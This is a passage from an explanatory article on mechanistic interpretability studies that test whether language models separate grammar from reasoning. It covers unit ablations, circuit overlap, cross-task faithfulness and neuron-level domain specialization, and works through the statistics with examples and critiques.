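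Disabling the selected units lowered theory of mind performance by 0.25 in the researchers' statistical model (95% credible interval 0.14 to 0.35). That was only 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) more than disabling the control units, which had no clear preference. Pragmatic reasoning fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) more than with the control units. Disabling the control units therefore caused drops about three-quarters as large. If these estimates are in log-odds, as is normal for this kind of regression, a model scoring 70% on theory of mind would fall to about 64.5% without the selected units and to about 66% without the control units.

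Tsvilodub and colleagues consider this suggestive evidence for functional integration. The small extra effect appears in both domains, but they may not share units. The selected set can contain over a thousand units, and some might serve theory of mind while others serve pragmatic reasoning. Disabling the whole set would then impair both.

The shared ability may also be something simpler than reasoning about minds. The researchers tested some of the models on entity tracking, which means following where things are as a text describes changes. Disabling the units identified with hidden-belief tasks or economic games impaired entity tracking about as much as it impaired the other two abilities. This makes sense because understanding a story in which someone moves keys from a bowl to a drawer requires keeping track of the keys.

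Unlike the two earlier studies, this one also tested language after disabling the theory of mind units. The estimated drop on the language tests was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.35. That range includes no damage, but also as much damage as the researchers found for theory of mind. They also could not show that pragmatic reasoning suffered more than general language ability, so the result does not complete a double dissociation.

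The human theory of mind network also helps people understand sarcasm, so sharing mechanisms between theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning wouldn't make models unlike the brain. If models do share these mechanisms, formal and functional competence could still be separate, since theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning both belong to functional competence.

### Why the effects are small or absent

Ten stories of each kind are probably too few to select a model's units reliably. Suppose the true difference in a unit's activity between the two kinds of story is 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. With n stories of each kind, the unit's t value will typically be about 0.8 × √(n/2), or 1.8 for ten stories and 5.7 for a hundred. But with ten stories, 1% of units with no preference will exceed a t of about 2.6 by chance. The top 1% of units could therefore miss many informative units and include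 many uninformative ones.

This doesn't explain why the arithmetic localizer failed, since it used 100 problems of each kind, but those problems lack variety. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks, which would at least make it harder for a unit to qualify just by responding to large numbers.

Averaging activity over tokens also shrinks any difference between the two kinds of theory of mind story, because the items open with identical instructions. A language model's activity at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so its activity during the instructions is the same for both kinds.

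Averaging could also distort the ranking of the outlier units discussed earlier, because the average includes the starting token. Suppose a unit has a value of 1,000 at the starting token and nearly zero elsewhere. Its average is 100 over a ten-token problem and 77 over a thirteen-token problem. In models that give each digit its own token, "151 + 192" is three tokens longer than "7 + 15". The unit's average would therefore be higher on easy problems only because they are shorter. It would rank near the bottom, and zeroing it could cripple the model. This might be why zeroing the bottom units did so much harm on MATH, but there seems to be no published check. A unit with a large negative value would rank near the top instead, so this explanation also requires most of the critical outliers to be positive.

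Tsvilodub and colleagues avoided averaging and used far more stories, and did find a larger effect than in their control. They attribute this to the larger set of stories. But they also changed the ranking rule, the control units and the tests, so their results can't show which change mattered.

Jamaa and colleagues also wonder whether block outputs are the wrong place to look, since much of the computation happens inside the blocks. An ability might also depend on a pattern across thousands of coordinates, without any small group being essential. The language localizer used the same kind of unit and produced large effects, which is some evidence against this explanation, though damage to outliers could have inflated those effects.

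Tsvilodub and colleagues' results give a more direct reason to doubt the method. They checked whether units selected on 90% of the items still distinguished target from control questions on the other 10%. The units found with stories about moral responsibility were among the most reliable, passing at least nine of ten checks. Yet disabling them was not clearly more harmful than disabling the control units. A unit can therefore respond consistently to a kind of question even if the model doesn't need that unit to answer it.

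Researchers have found a similar gap between activity and importance in a much larger kind of component. Some models contain many alternative feed-forward layers, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), researchers tested one such model, Command A+, by disabling experts, and found that the experts' apparent specialization mostly disappeared under this test.

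It's also possible that these models have no separate parts for reasoning or theory of mind. The small effects would fit that, as would the lack of any clear difference between model sizes in the ablations by Tsvilodub and colleagues. But a localizer that selects the wrong units would produce the same result even in a model with specialized parts. A fairer search would choose units by their estimated effect on the answer, as Han and colleagues did when looking for reasoning neurons.

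## Circuits for grammar tasks compared with circuits for reasoning tasks

For each of several grammar and reasoning tasks, Hanna and colleagues looked for a circuit, a small subgraph of a model that can reproduce the model's behaviour on the task. They chose the parts of each circuit by estimating how much each part affects the model's answers. If a model has something like the brain's language network, circuits for different grammar tasks should resemble each other and differ from circuits for reasoning tasks.

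Whether grammar circuits resemble each other more than they resemble reasoning circuits depends on the measure. They share only slightly more connections with each other than with reasoning circuits, but a circuit for one grammar task usually performs other grammar tasks better than it performs reasoning tasks. In a study published in *Computational Linguistics* in March 2026, Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models they studied have no single grammar region, but that grammar tasks may still share mechanisms that reasoning tasks don't use.

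### What a circuit is

Since each attention head and MLP can affect every later component through the running total, researchers can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final output, and the edges run from each component to those after it. Even GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. A circuit usually keeps no more than 5% of a model's edges.

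To find a circuit, researchers need minimal pairs, such as "The keys on the cabinet" (the clean input) and "The key on the cabinet" (the corrupted input), and a score, m. Here, m is the total probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs.

To test a circuit, they run the model on the clean input, but every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted input. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer "are", even though almost all of its connections now carry values from the sentence about one key. Faithfulness measures how much of the original behaviour survives:

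F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is the intact model's score on the clean input, m_∅ is its score when every edge carries corrupted values, and m_C is its score when only the circuit carries clean ones. If m is 0.80, m_∅ is −0.70 and m_C is 0.62, then F = 1.32 / 1.50 = 0.88, so the circuit recovers 88% of the behaviour. F can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out edges that push towards the wrong answer.

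This test shows whether a set of connections is sufficient for a task, which the ablations in the previous sections could not. It also avoids setting anything to zero, one of the practices that Hanna and colleagues criticize in the work on language-selective units.

The agreement circuit contains what the model uses to choose between "is" and "are", which is only part of what it needs to process a sentence. The values outside the circuit come from running the model on the corrupted input, which is also ordinary English. Anything the model does identically for both sentences, such as treating "on the cabinet" as a phrase, can therefore stay outside the circuit. The sentence localizer, by contrast, identifies activity that sentences in general have in common. A model could have a general language system that the localizer finds and these circuits mostly leave out.

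### How attribution patching works

The direct way to find important edges is to replace the value of one edge at a time with its corrupted value and measure how much the score changes. This takes a separate run for every edge, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to find gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when a value changes slightly.

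For an edge from component u to a later component v, the estimate is

effect ≈ (z′ − z) · g

Here z is u's output on the clean input, z′ is its output on the corrupted input, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to v's input. All three are lists of numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose that u's output has only two numbers, (2.0, 0.5) on the clean input and (1.6, 0.7) on the corrupted one, and that g is (0.30, −0.10):

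effect ≈ (−0.4 × 0.30) + (0.2 × −0.10) = −0.14

Corrupting this edge should lower the score by about 0.14, from 0.80 to 0.66.

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same from the clean value to the corrupted one, and it can be badly wrong when the gradient changes. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with some value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, corrupting it lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero.

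In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced a version that averages the gradient over several blends of the two inputs. In the example, if the value moves evenly from 0 to 3, five blends would give values of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the others, so it averages 0.2 and the estimate becomes −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. That is still not −1, but the method would no longer miss the edge. In practice, the simpler method's circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges.

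The later study used the improved version. For each task, the researchers ranked the edges by the absolute value of their estimated effect and kept the fewest top edges needed to reach 85% faithfulness. The method ranks edges better than it estimates their effects. If it ranks a vital edge too low, the circuit has to include many less important edges to reach the threshold, which can distort comparisons between circuits.

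### The tasks and models

The study uses five formal and five functional tasks, following Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence. The examples below are slightly simplified.

| Task | What it tests | Input | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | | | |
| Subject–verb agreement | Syntax | The keys on the cabinet | are |
| Gendered pronouns | Syntax | The heroine went home because | she |
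| Negative polarity | Syntax | The customer that the managers liked has | never (not "ever") |
| Hypernymy | Word meaning | Roses are a type of | flower |
| Wug test | Word formation | First, there was one trult. Now there are two | trults |
| **Functional** | | | |
| Indirect object | Tracking a situation | Alice and Bob went shopping. Then Alice gave some water to | Bob |
| Entity tracking | Tracking a situation | The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q. Box F contains the | apple |
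| Coloured objects | Tracking a situation | I see an orange textbook and a red puzzle. What colour is the textbook? | orange |
| Greater-than | Formal reasoning | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 | 43 to 99 |
| Country–capital | World knowledge | France, whose capital, | Paris |

The researchers also reversed the last task, asking for the country from its capital, so they compared 11 circuits in each model.

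Some of these tasks don't clearly belong in their group. Knowing that roses are flowers could count as knowledge of the world as much as knowledge of the word "rose". In the three situation tasks, the answer is always a word from the input, so their circuits may have more to do with finding and copying a word than with understanding a situation.

The five models were Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. These were the largest models the method could handle with the available memory. All are base models, without instruction tuning. The researchers used 500 examples of each task.

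### Few shared connections

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. If one circuit has 100 edges, another has 300 and they share 60, the IoU is 60 / 340, or about 0.18. Two identical circuits have an IoU of 1.

Averaged over the five models, the median IoU was 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between a formal and a functional circuit. For circuits of equal size, an IoU of 0.15 means that each shares about a quarter of its edges with the other, and 0.11 means about a fifth. These overlaps are far greater than chance, since two random sets of edges of these sizes would have an IoU of around 0.01 or less. But the gap between pairs of formal circuits and mixed pairs is only 0.04, and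 a language network should produce a large one.

Grouping the circuits by their patterns of overlap did not separate grammar tasks from reasoning tasks either. The circuits for the Wug test, subject–verb agreement and negative polarity grouped together, but the next to join them was the circuit for greater-than, a reasoning task. The hypernymy circuit joined those for the three situation tasks.

IoU is hard to interpret when circuits differ in size. The agreement circuit contains 0.71% of a model's edges on average, while the coloured-objects circuit contains 3.00%. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, their IoU would be only about 0.24. The researchers therefore also calculated recall, the share of one circuit's edges that another circuit includes. Most other circuits included much of the small agreement and pronoun circuits but not much of the larger formal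 circuits, such as the one for hypernymy, so functional circuits don't generally contain the formal ones.

The two tasks about capitals are almost the same task, and their circuits had an IoU of 0.43, the highest in the study. That figure is a more realistic standard than an IoU of 1. The three situation tasks averaged 0.27. Both figures are well above the median for formal tasks, so the method can detect similar circuits when they exist.

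Some of the difference between circuits is probably noise. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the examples for three tasks and searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Circuits for the same task in the same model had an average IoU of only 0.56. Changing the method's settings sometimes left almost no overlap. However, many of the circuits were tiny, with as few as three edges, so a change of one or two edges could lower the IoU sharply.

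Prompt wording may also affect which circuits are found. Méloux and colleagues found fairly stable circuits when they paraphrased the prompts, with an average IoU of 0.80. But *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different sentence templates for one task activate distinct circuits. Each formal task in Hanna and colleagues' study uses its own kind of sentence, which could make the tasks' circuits look less alike than the underlying grammar mechanisms are.

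Noise of this kind would lower the IoU between all circuits and shrink any real gap between the groups, so an IoU of 0.15 doesn't prove that grammar tasks use different mechanisms. But such noise isn't evidence for a shared grammar region.

### Tasks without language, and the MLP backbone

All ten main tasks use English sentences, so formal and functional circuits might overlap just because the model has to read the question. Hanna and colleagues checked this with two tasks that contain no sentences. Math consists of sums such as "25 + 3 =". They ran Math only on Llama-3 8B, which treats any number of up to three digits as a single token. In Echo, the model sees two solved examples and then has to repeat the last of four random tokens.

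The circuits for Math and Echo had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits, close to the median of 0.11 for functional tasks that use sentences. Reading English therefore explains little of the overlap. Math did not overlap especially strongly with greater-than, although both involve numbers. Echo overlapped slightly more with the three situation tasks than with most others, which would make sense if those circuits partly copy words. But it also overlapped more with hypernymy, which involves no copying.

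The researchers then found that every circuit included all of the model's MLPs, and that most of the edges common to all circuits connected one MLP to another. Hanna and colleagues call this shared part an "MLP backbone". It extended through the whole model, which suggests that it does more than prepare the input, since a part that only did that should lie in the early layers.

When they excluded this shared network, circuits shrank to half their size or less, while the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The excluded edges cannot all have been common to every circuit, because any two circuits would then have shared at least half their edges and had an IoU of at least one third. The researchers probably removed all the connections among the shared components, including some that only certain circuits use. Their conclusion that the backbone is the main source of overlap seems too strong,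 because the rest of the circuits overlap almost as much relative to their size.

It's also unclear whether tasks that share an MLP use it for the same thing. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, and two tasks could rely on different ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this by disabling circuits for six tasks in five models of two to four billion parameters. The tasks ranged from addition to science questions but did not include grammar. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy more than disabling another task's circuit did, but the difference was only 0.7 percentage points when the circuits consisted of whole MLPs and attention heads, compared with 29.4 points when they consisted of MLP neurons.

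These figures come from the same improved form of attribution patching that Hanna and colleagues used. They suggest that whole MLPs shared between two tasks are weak evidence for a shared mechanism, since almost any two tasks will share some. They also suggest that tasks may use separate mechanisms inside the same MLP.

### Running one task's circuit on another task

Hanna and colleagues also measured similarity by cross-task faithfulness. They took the circuit for one task, gave the model inputs from a different task, and corrupted everything outside the circuit. If an agreement circuit can also do the Wug test, the two tasks probably use some of the same mechanisms. The table compares the medians for the two measures.

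| Circuits compared | IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal with formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Functional with functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Formal with functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

A circuit for one formal task typically recovers 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, while circuits recover only 1% or 5% when one task is formal and the other involves reasoning. This difference is a sign of separation between the two kinds of circuit, but 11% is still very little compared with the 85% or more that each circuit recovers on its own task.

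The result was clearer when the researchers clustered the tasks by how well each circuit performed them. All five formal tasks formed one cluster, which included none of the six functional tasks. The two capitals tasks, which are functional, formed a separate pair. If tasks merged at random, a particular five out of eleven would form their own branch only about once in 600 attempts.

The researchers repeated the analysis with whole components instead of edges, and again with what they call neurons, the individual coordinates of each component's output before the model adds it to the running total. These are neither MLP neurons nor coordinates of a block's output. Overlap again showed no distinct formal group, and cross-task faithfulness separated the formal tasks even more clearly than it had for edges. For example, the whole-component circuits for negative polarity and subject–verb agreement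 did fairly well on each other's tasks, and also on the Wug test and gendered pronouns.

These repeats show that the result doesn't depend on looking at edges, but they use the same tasks and models, so they don't show that it holds for other grammar and reasoning tasks. The whole-component circuits are also large, at about a quarter of the model. Larger circuits tend to do better on other tasks, but this alone doesn't explain why formal circuits do better on formal tasks in particular. The MLP backbone doesn't explain this either, because every circuit includes it.

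The formal and functional tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In most formal tasks, the model must choose between two closely related forms, such as "is" and "are" or "he" and "she", while in functional tasks the answers are names, objects, colours or numbers. This difference could partly explain the clusters. The hypernymy task is some evidence against this explanation, because its answers are ordinary nouns like "flower" but it still joined the formal cluster.

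### Which measure is better

The two measures can disagree because IoU counts every shared edge equally, while faithfulness depends on what the shared edges do. Suppose two circuits of 100 edges share 20. Their IoU is 0.11, but if those 20 edges account for most of the model's performance on both tasks, each circuit could perform the other's task well. Two circuits could also share 80 edges and still fail at each other's tasks because each lacks one edge that the other's task requires.

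Unlike IoU, faithfulness can also depend on which task's circuit is tested on the other task. Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that the circuits for hypernymy and for naming a capital's country in GPT-2 small had an IoU of 0.58, counting components instead of edges. The hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. The hypernymy circuit was much larger, which probably contributed to its higher score. Across all pairs of tasks, the two measures correlated at 0.86, so they usually give similar results for circuits that are very similar or very different. They are least consistent when the overlap is moderate.

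Hanna and colleagues argue that a good measure of circuit overlap should account for how important each shared part is to both tasks. Weighting edges by their estimated effects would do this directly, but the estimates are too inaccurate. Running one task's circuit on the other task avoids this problem, because a circuit that includes the other task's most important edges should perform that task better.

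A high score can be trusted because if a circuit can perform a task it was not selected for, the overlap must include something useful. A low score is much less informative. A task may need a chain of steps, and a circuit that contains nine out of ten of them could still score close to zero. For instance, the indirect-object task requires finding a name earlier in the text. A grammar circuit without the attention heads that do this would fail, even if it contained everything else the task needs. The scores of 0.01 and 0.05 between formal and functional tasks therefore don't show that the two kinds of task have almost nothing in common.

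The researchers also draw a parallel with dual-task studies, in which people do two tasks at once. If performance suffers, the tasks probably compete for the same brain resources. But such interference suggests that both tasks need a resource, while cross-task faithfulness tests whether the circuit for one task is enough for the other. Disabling the circuit for one task and measuring performance on another would be a closer parallel, and a double dissociation also requires this test.

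Formal tasks do have something in common when measured by cross-task faithfulness, which is probably a better test than overlap of whether two circuits can do the same job. But overlap is better for testing whether the circuits are in the same place, and the brain's language network is defined by location. A similar network in a model should therefore show up as substantial overlap between formal circuits, which Hanna and colleagues did not find at the level of edges or whole components.

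Overlap is less conclusive when circuits are made of very small units, because even examples of the same task can involve different units. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit of MLP neurons for each example, and neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical circuit. Low overlap between the neuron circuits for two grammar tasks is therefore not good evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms.

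### Gaps in the evidence

Of the five functional tasks, three involve tracking a situation, one tests formal reasoning, and one tests world knowledge. The reasoning task only requires the model to pick a two-digit number larger than another. None of the tasks needs several steps of deduction, and every answer is a short continuation of the text. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether grammar is separate from the reasoning that current models do when they solve a hard mathematical problem.

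The study includes no test of social reasoning because models of this size were generally poor at it, and researchers can't find a meaningful circuit for a task that a model fails. It therefore has no counterpart to the theory of mind network, one of the clearest examples in the brain of separation from language. Phonology is also missing because the models work only with text.

Hanna and colleagues expect similar results in instruction-tuned models, since earlier work suggests that instruction tuning mostly strengthens existing circuits. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and larger models with much better reasoning could be organized differently. Han and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a larger study. They also object that the functional category combines abilities that depend on several brain networks.

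## Overlap and ablation across forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks and split reasoning into formal, physical and social domains. In six large models, tasks from the same domain shared more MLP neurons than tasks from different domains. Disabling the neurons for one task did about ten times as much damage to other tasks in its domain as to tasks outside it. They conclude that language models develop the same modular organization as the human brain.

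These experiments are the best evidence so far that some neurons in a large model matter for grammar and hardly at all for reasoning. The comparison with the brain is less certain, partly because the "language neurons" probably contribute little to understanding a sentence.

### Tasks and models

Eight tasks test language, 20 formal reasoning, nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. The formal group consists of nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven tasks on computer code and simple algorithms, such as sorting numbers. The language, formal and social domains correspond to the brain's language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks, respectively. The physical domain corresponds to a fourth network, which responds when people judge how objects will behave.

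Each task has between 204 and 2,664 minimal pairs. The table shows one pair from each domain.

| Domain | Original input | Answer | Alternative input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | The actresses | stand | The actress | stands |
| Formal | 132 - 129 = | 3 | 130 - 129 = | 1 |
| Physical | Ravi dropped a hollow rubber duck into the bath tub water. | floats | Ravi dropped a heavy iron chain into the deep swimming pool. | sinks |
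| Social | Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel? | joyful | Ali just lost the competition. How does Ali feel? | sad |

The physical pair is not very minimal, since the object, its material and the place all change. Seven of the nine physical tasks use pairs like this.

The models come from four families and have 24 to 123 billion parameters, compared with two to eight billion in the study by Hanna and colleagues. All are instruction-tuned. Han and colleagues included a task for a model only if the model got both versions right in at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Average scores were similar across the domains, from 81% for physical reasoning to 85% for formal reasoning.

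### Choosing the neurons

The researchers applied the simple form of attribution patching to MLP neurons instead of connections. A neuron's score is positive if its value on the original input favours the correct answer.

Each neuron's scores were added up over all the pairs in a task, and the neurons with the highest positive totals were kept, up to 0.1% of the model's MLP neurons. This limit was 1,311 neurons in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

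They measured the scores only at the last token before the answer, where the model predicts the next token. The scores therefore exclude much of the model's processing of the question, which happens at earlier tokens.

### Overlap between tasks

Han and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, as Hanna and colleagues did. The index averaged 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for two from different domains. These are raw values, while the paper's main diagram shows rescaled ones. Because each task's set of neurons is the same size within a model, tasks from the same domain share a little under a quarter of their neurons on average, and tasks from different domains about 6%.

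Two random sets would share far fewer. If each set contains a fraction p of a model's N neurons, they should have about p²N neurons in common, out of 2pN − p²N in at least one of them. The expected Jaccard index is therefore

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p) = 0.001 / 1.999 ≈ 0.05%

Two tasks from different domains share about 60 times as many neurons as two random sets would. In the smallest model, they share about 75, compared with one or two for random sets. So the domains are far from independent, though clearly distinguishable.

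This baseline is slightly too low, because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers. But even if every set came from the same quarter of the model's neurons, chance overlap would be only 0.2%.

The researchers also checked whether the domains would emerge from the overlaps alone. They clustered the tasks into four groups and compared these with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. The index was 0.78. If the only error had been grouping three social tasks with the physical ones, it would have been 0.89, so the real clustering must have contained more errors than that. Because the researchers fixed the number of groups at four, they could not have found that the tasks fall more naturally into three groups or six.

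### Disabling one task's neurons during another task

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers selected them on one task and disabled them by patching while the model did another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Suppose the neurons come from an addition task and the model is now reading about the rubber duck. Patching gives those neurons the values they would have had for the iron chain. If the model still answers "floats", it wasn't relying on them to tell the two cases apart.

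Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Formal reasoning strongly influences the same-domain average because it supplies 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. Giving each domain equal weight lowers that average to 19.1 points, still about eight times the drop across domains.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Own neurons disabled: drop in same domain | Own neurons disabled: drop in other domains | Other domains' neurons disabled: drop in this domain |
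|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show the pattern of a double dissociation. Disabling language neurons damages other language tasks but spares reasoning, and disabling reasoning neurons spares language. Earlier experiments on localizers and circuits had not shown this.

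The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating neurons from other social tasks lowered scores on social tasks by 7.9 points, while ablating neurons from other domains lowered them by 3.7. The difference between damage inside and outside the social domain was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15), though the overlap result for social tasks was significant.

All six models showed the overall pattern. The ratio of damage within domains to damage across them ranged from 6.1 in Mistral-Small-24B to 12.3 in OLMo-2-32B.

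### How much depends on patching

Patching could make language neurons look more selective than they are. The two versions of a reasoning problem usually have almost the same grammar, as with "Ali just won" and "Ali just lost". A neuron that tracks grammar will have nearly the same value in both, so swapping the values does almost nothing, even if the neuron is essential for reading the problem.

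Mean ablation and zeroing don't have this weakness, because they remove whatever the neurons carry. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment with both methods in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the drop in the same domain, then in other domains.

| Neurons disabled | Patching | Mean ablation | Zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
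| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Reasoning scores still fell by less than one point when the researchers removed the language neurons' activity altogether. This largely resolves the concern about patching, at least for this model. It also makes outlier units an unlikely explanation, since losing a critical outlier should lower scores in every domain.

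However, mean ablation and zeroing also did much less damage within each domain. Patching misleads the model by inserting a value that favours the wrong answer, while the other two methods only remove information. The 25.9-point average therefore does not measure how much ability a model loses without these neurons. For physical and social reasoning, mean ablation and zeroing reduced performance by less than four points, so the model mostly does not need these neurons.

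### What the language neurons probably do

A model without its language neurons solves word problems about logic, objects and emotions almost as well as before. A person who loses the language network, like the two men with aphasia described earlier, can no longer follow such problems. If these neurons were the model's equivalent of the language network, its scores should have dropped sharply.

The method of selection probably explains why they don't. As with Hanna and colleagues' circuits, anything the model does identically for both inputs cancels out, and the scores come only from the last token. The method therefore selects neurons that help choose "stand" over "stands", and these may contribute little to working out what a sentence means. The experiment separates choosing a correct form from choosing a correct conclusion, which is a real division but a narrower one than that between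 language and thought in the brain.

It's also possible that the model uses these neurons for comprehension but has many others that can do the same job. Disabling a much larger set would help test this, and the researchers tried larger sets. The table shows how the results change with the share of neurons selected. The accuracy drops are again from Qwen2.5-32B with patching, and weight each domain equally.

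| Neurons selected | Chance overlap | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Drop within domains | Drop across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains is statistically reliable at every selection size, but it shrinks quickly as more neurons are selected. With 5% of neurons selected, tasks from different domains share nearly as many as tasks from the same domain, and disabling one task's neurons lowers performance on tasks in other domains by about 17 points. The few neurons that matter most for each task are therefore much more specialized than the many that matter a little. These figures combine all four domains, so they don't show how much of the damage to other domains came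 from disabling language neurons.

### Text written by damaged models

Han and colleagues also looked at what a model writes after ablation. They asked Qwen2.5-32B to compare a rubber band left in a hot car for several days with one kept at room temperature. For this test they zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a whole domain, about 88,000, so that the effects would be visible in a single answer.

Without its language neurons, the model made syntax and word-formation errors, such as "entangment", but still predicted that the heated band would pull back more weakly and not return fully to its original length. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatical sentences but predicted that the heated band would return closer to its original length, which the researchers count as wrong.

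This is much closer to a selective loss of grammar than the strings of repeated syllables that AlKhamissi and colleagues got by zeroing localizer units. It also suggests that the model could still understand the question with 5% of its neurons gone. But it is one question put to one model, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. A proper test would score several hundred such answers for grammar and for content.

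### Shared vocabulary, formats and answers

Tasks in the same domain tend to use the same words. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. The overlaps might therefore reflect what the problems are about and have little to do with how the model solves them.

To check, the researchers used four measures of similarity between the tasks' prompts and clustered the tasks by each one. Counts of shared words gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.12. Average word meanings gave 0.36, and vectors from a model trained to compare the meanings of sentences gave 0.39. The vectors that Qwen2.5-32B assigns to tokens before any processing gave 0.04. All four scores are far below the 0.78 from neuron overlap.

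They also tested whether two tasks from the same domain share more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict. The tasks did, on every measure of similarity. The extra overlap was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations after controlling for three of the measures, but only 0.14 after controlling for sentence meaning. A good part of the domain effect, though not all of it, may therefore be related to similarity of meaning.

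These controls compare only the prompts, but the researchers chose neurons for their effect on the answer, so similar answers are at least as serious a concern. A neuron that helps the model produce numbers could rank highly for every arithmetic task without doing any arithmetic. According to Han and colleagues, arithmetic problems in different formats rely on the same neurons, even though some have answers in digits and others in words. That counts against this explanation, at least for arithmetic.

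Prompt format might also explain the overlap. The seven physical tasks with changing scenarios all show the model two solved examples under the same question and then a new case. Three social tasks also begin with two solved examples. If format mattered more than content, those three should share more neurons with the physical tasks than with the other social ones. Domain averages don't settle this, and neither does the clustering, since with an index of 0.78 it could still have grouped those three with the physical tasks.

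### The GPT-2 baseline

The researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). The model got both versions right in 77% of language pairs but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. The reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions.

In GPT-2, tasks in the same domain overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times as much in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio dropped to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. Leaving out any other domain made little difference. GPT-2 thus separates language from the other domains but barely separates the three kinds of reasoning, none of which it can do.

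GPT-2 doesn't have the four domains, so the prompts and the method don't produce them by themselves. If shared vocabulary were enough, GPT-2 should have had them too, because it also represents the meanings of words like "sad" and "heavy".

GPT-2 is a weak comparison in other respects, though. The top 0.1% of its 36,864 MLP neurons is only 37, and overlaps between sets that small are noisy. Attribution patching also has little to find in a model that gives the same answer to both versions. GPT-2's effect was roughly half that of the weakest large model (Cohen's d of 0.37 against 0.68), not an order of magnitude weaker, as the paper claims. A better baseline would be a partly trained model, similar in size to the main six, that could do only some of the reasoning tasks.

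### Near-duplicate tasks

Some tasks within a domain are almost the same. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks share one design and differ in whether they use two or three numbers, addition and subtraction or multiplication and division, and digits or words. Such tasks should share neurons even in a model with no general system for formal reasoning.

Near-duplicate tasks can't explain the whole result for formal reasoning. The 20 tasks form 190 pairs, 63 of which join two tasks of the same type (arithmetic, logic, or code and algorithms). If disabling neurons harmed only tasks of the same type, those 63 pairs would need an average drop of about 96 points to produce the average of 32.0 over all 190, and the model would have to fail almost every question in them.

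The same calculation works for tasks with similar answers. Thirteen of the formal tasks usually have numerical answers, which makes 78 pairs. Those pairs would need an average drop of 78 points to account for the whole effect, which is very unlikely. So arithmetic, logic and code probably share some neurons that matter for all of them.

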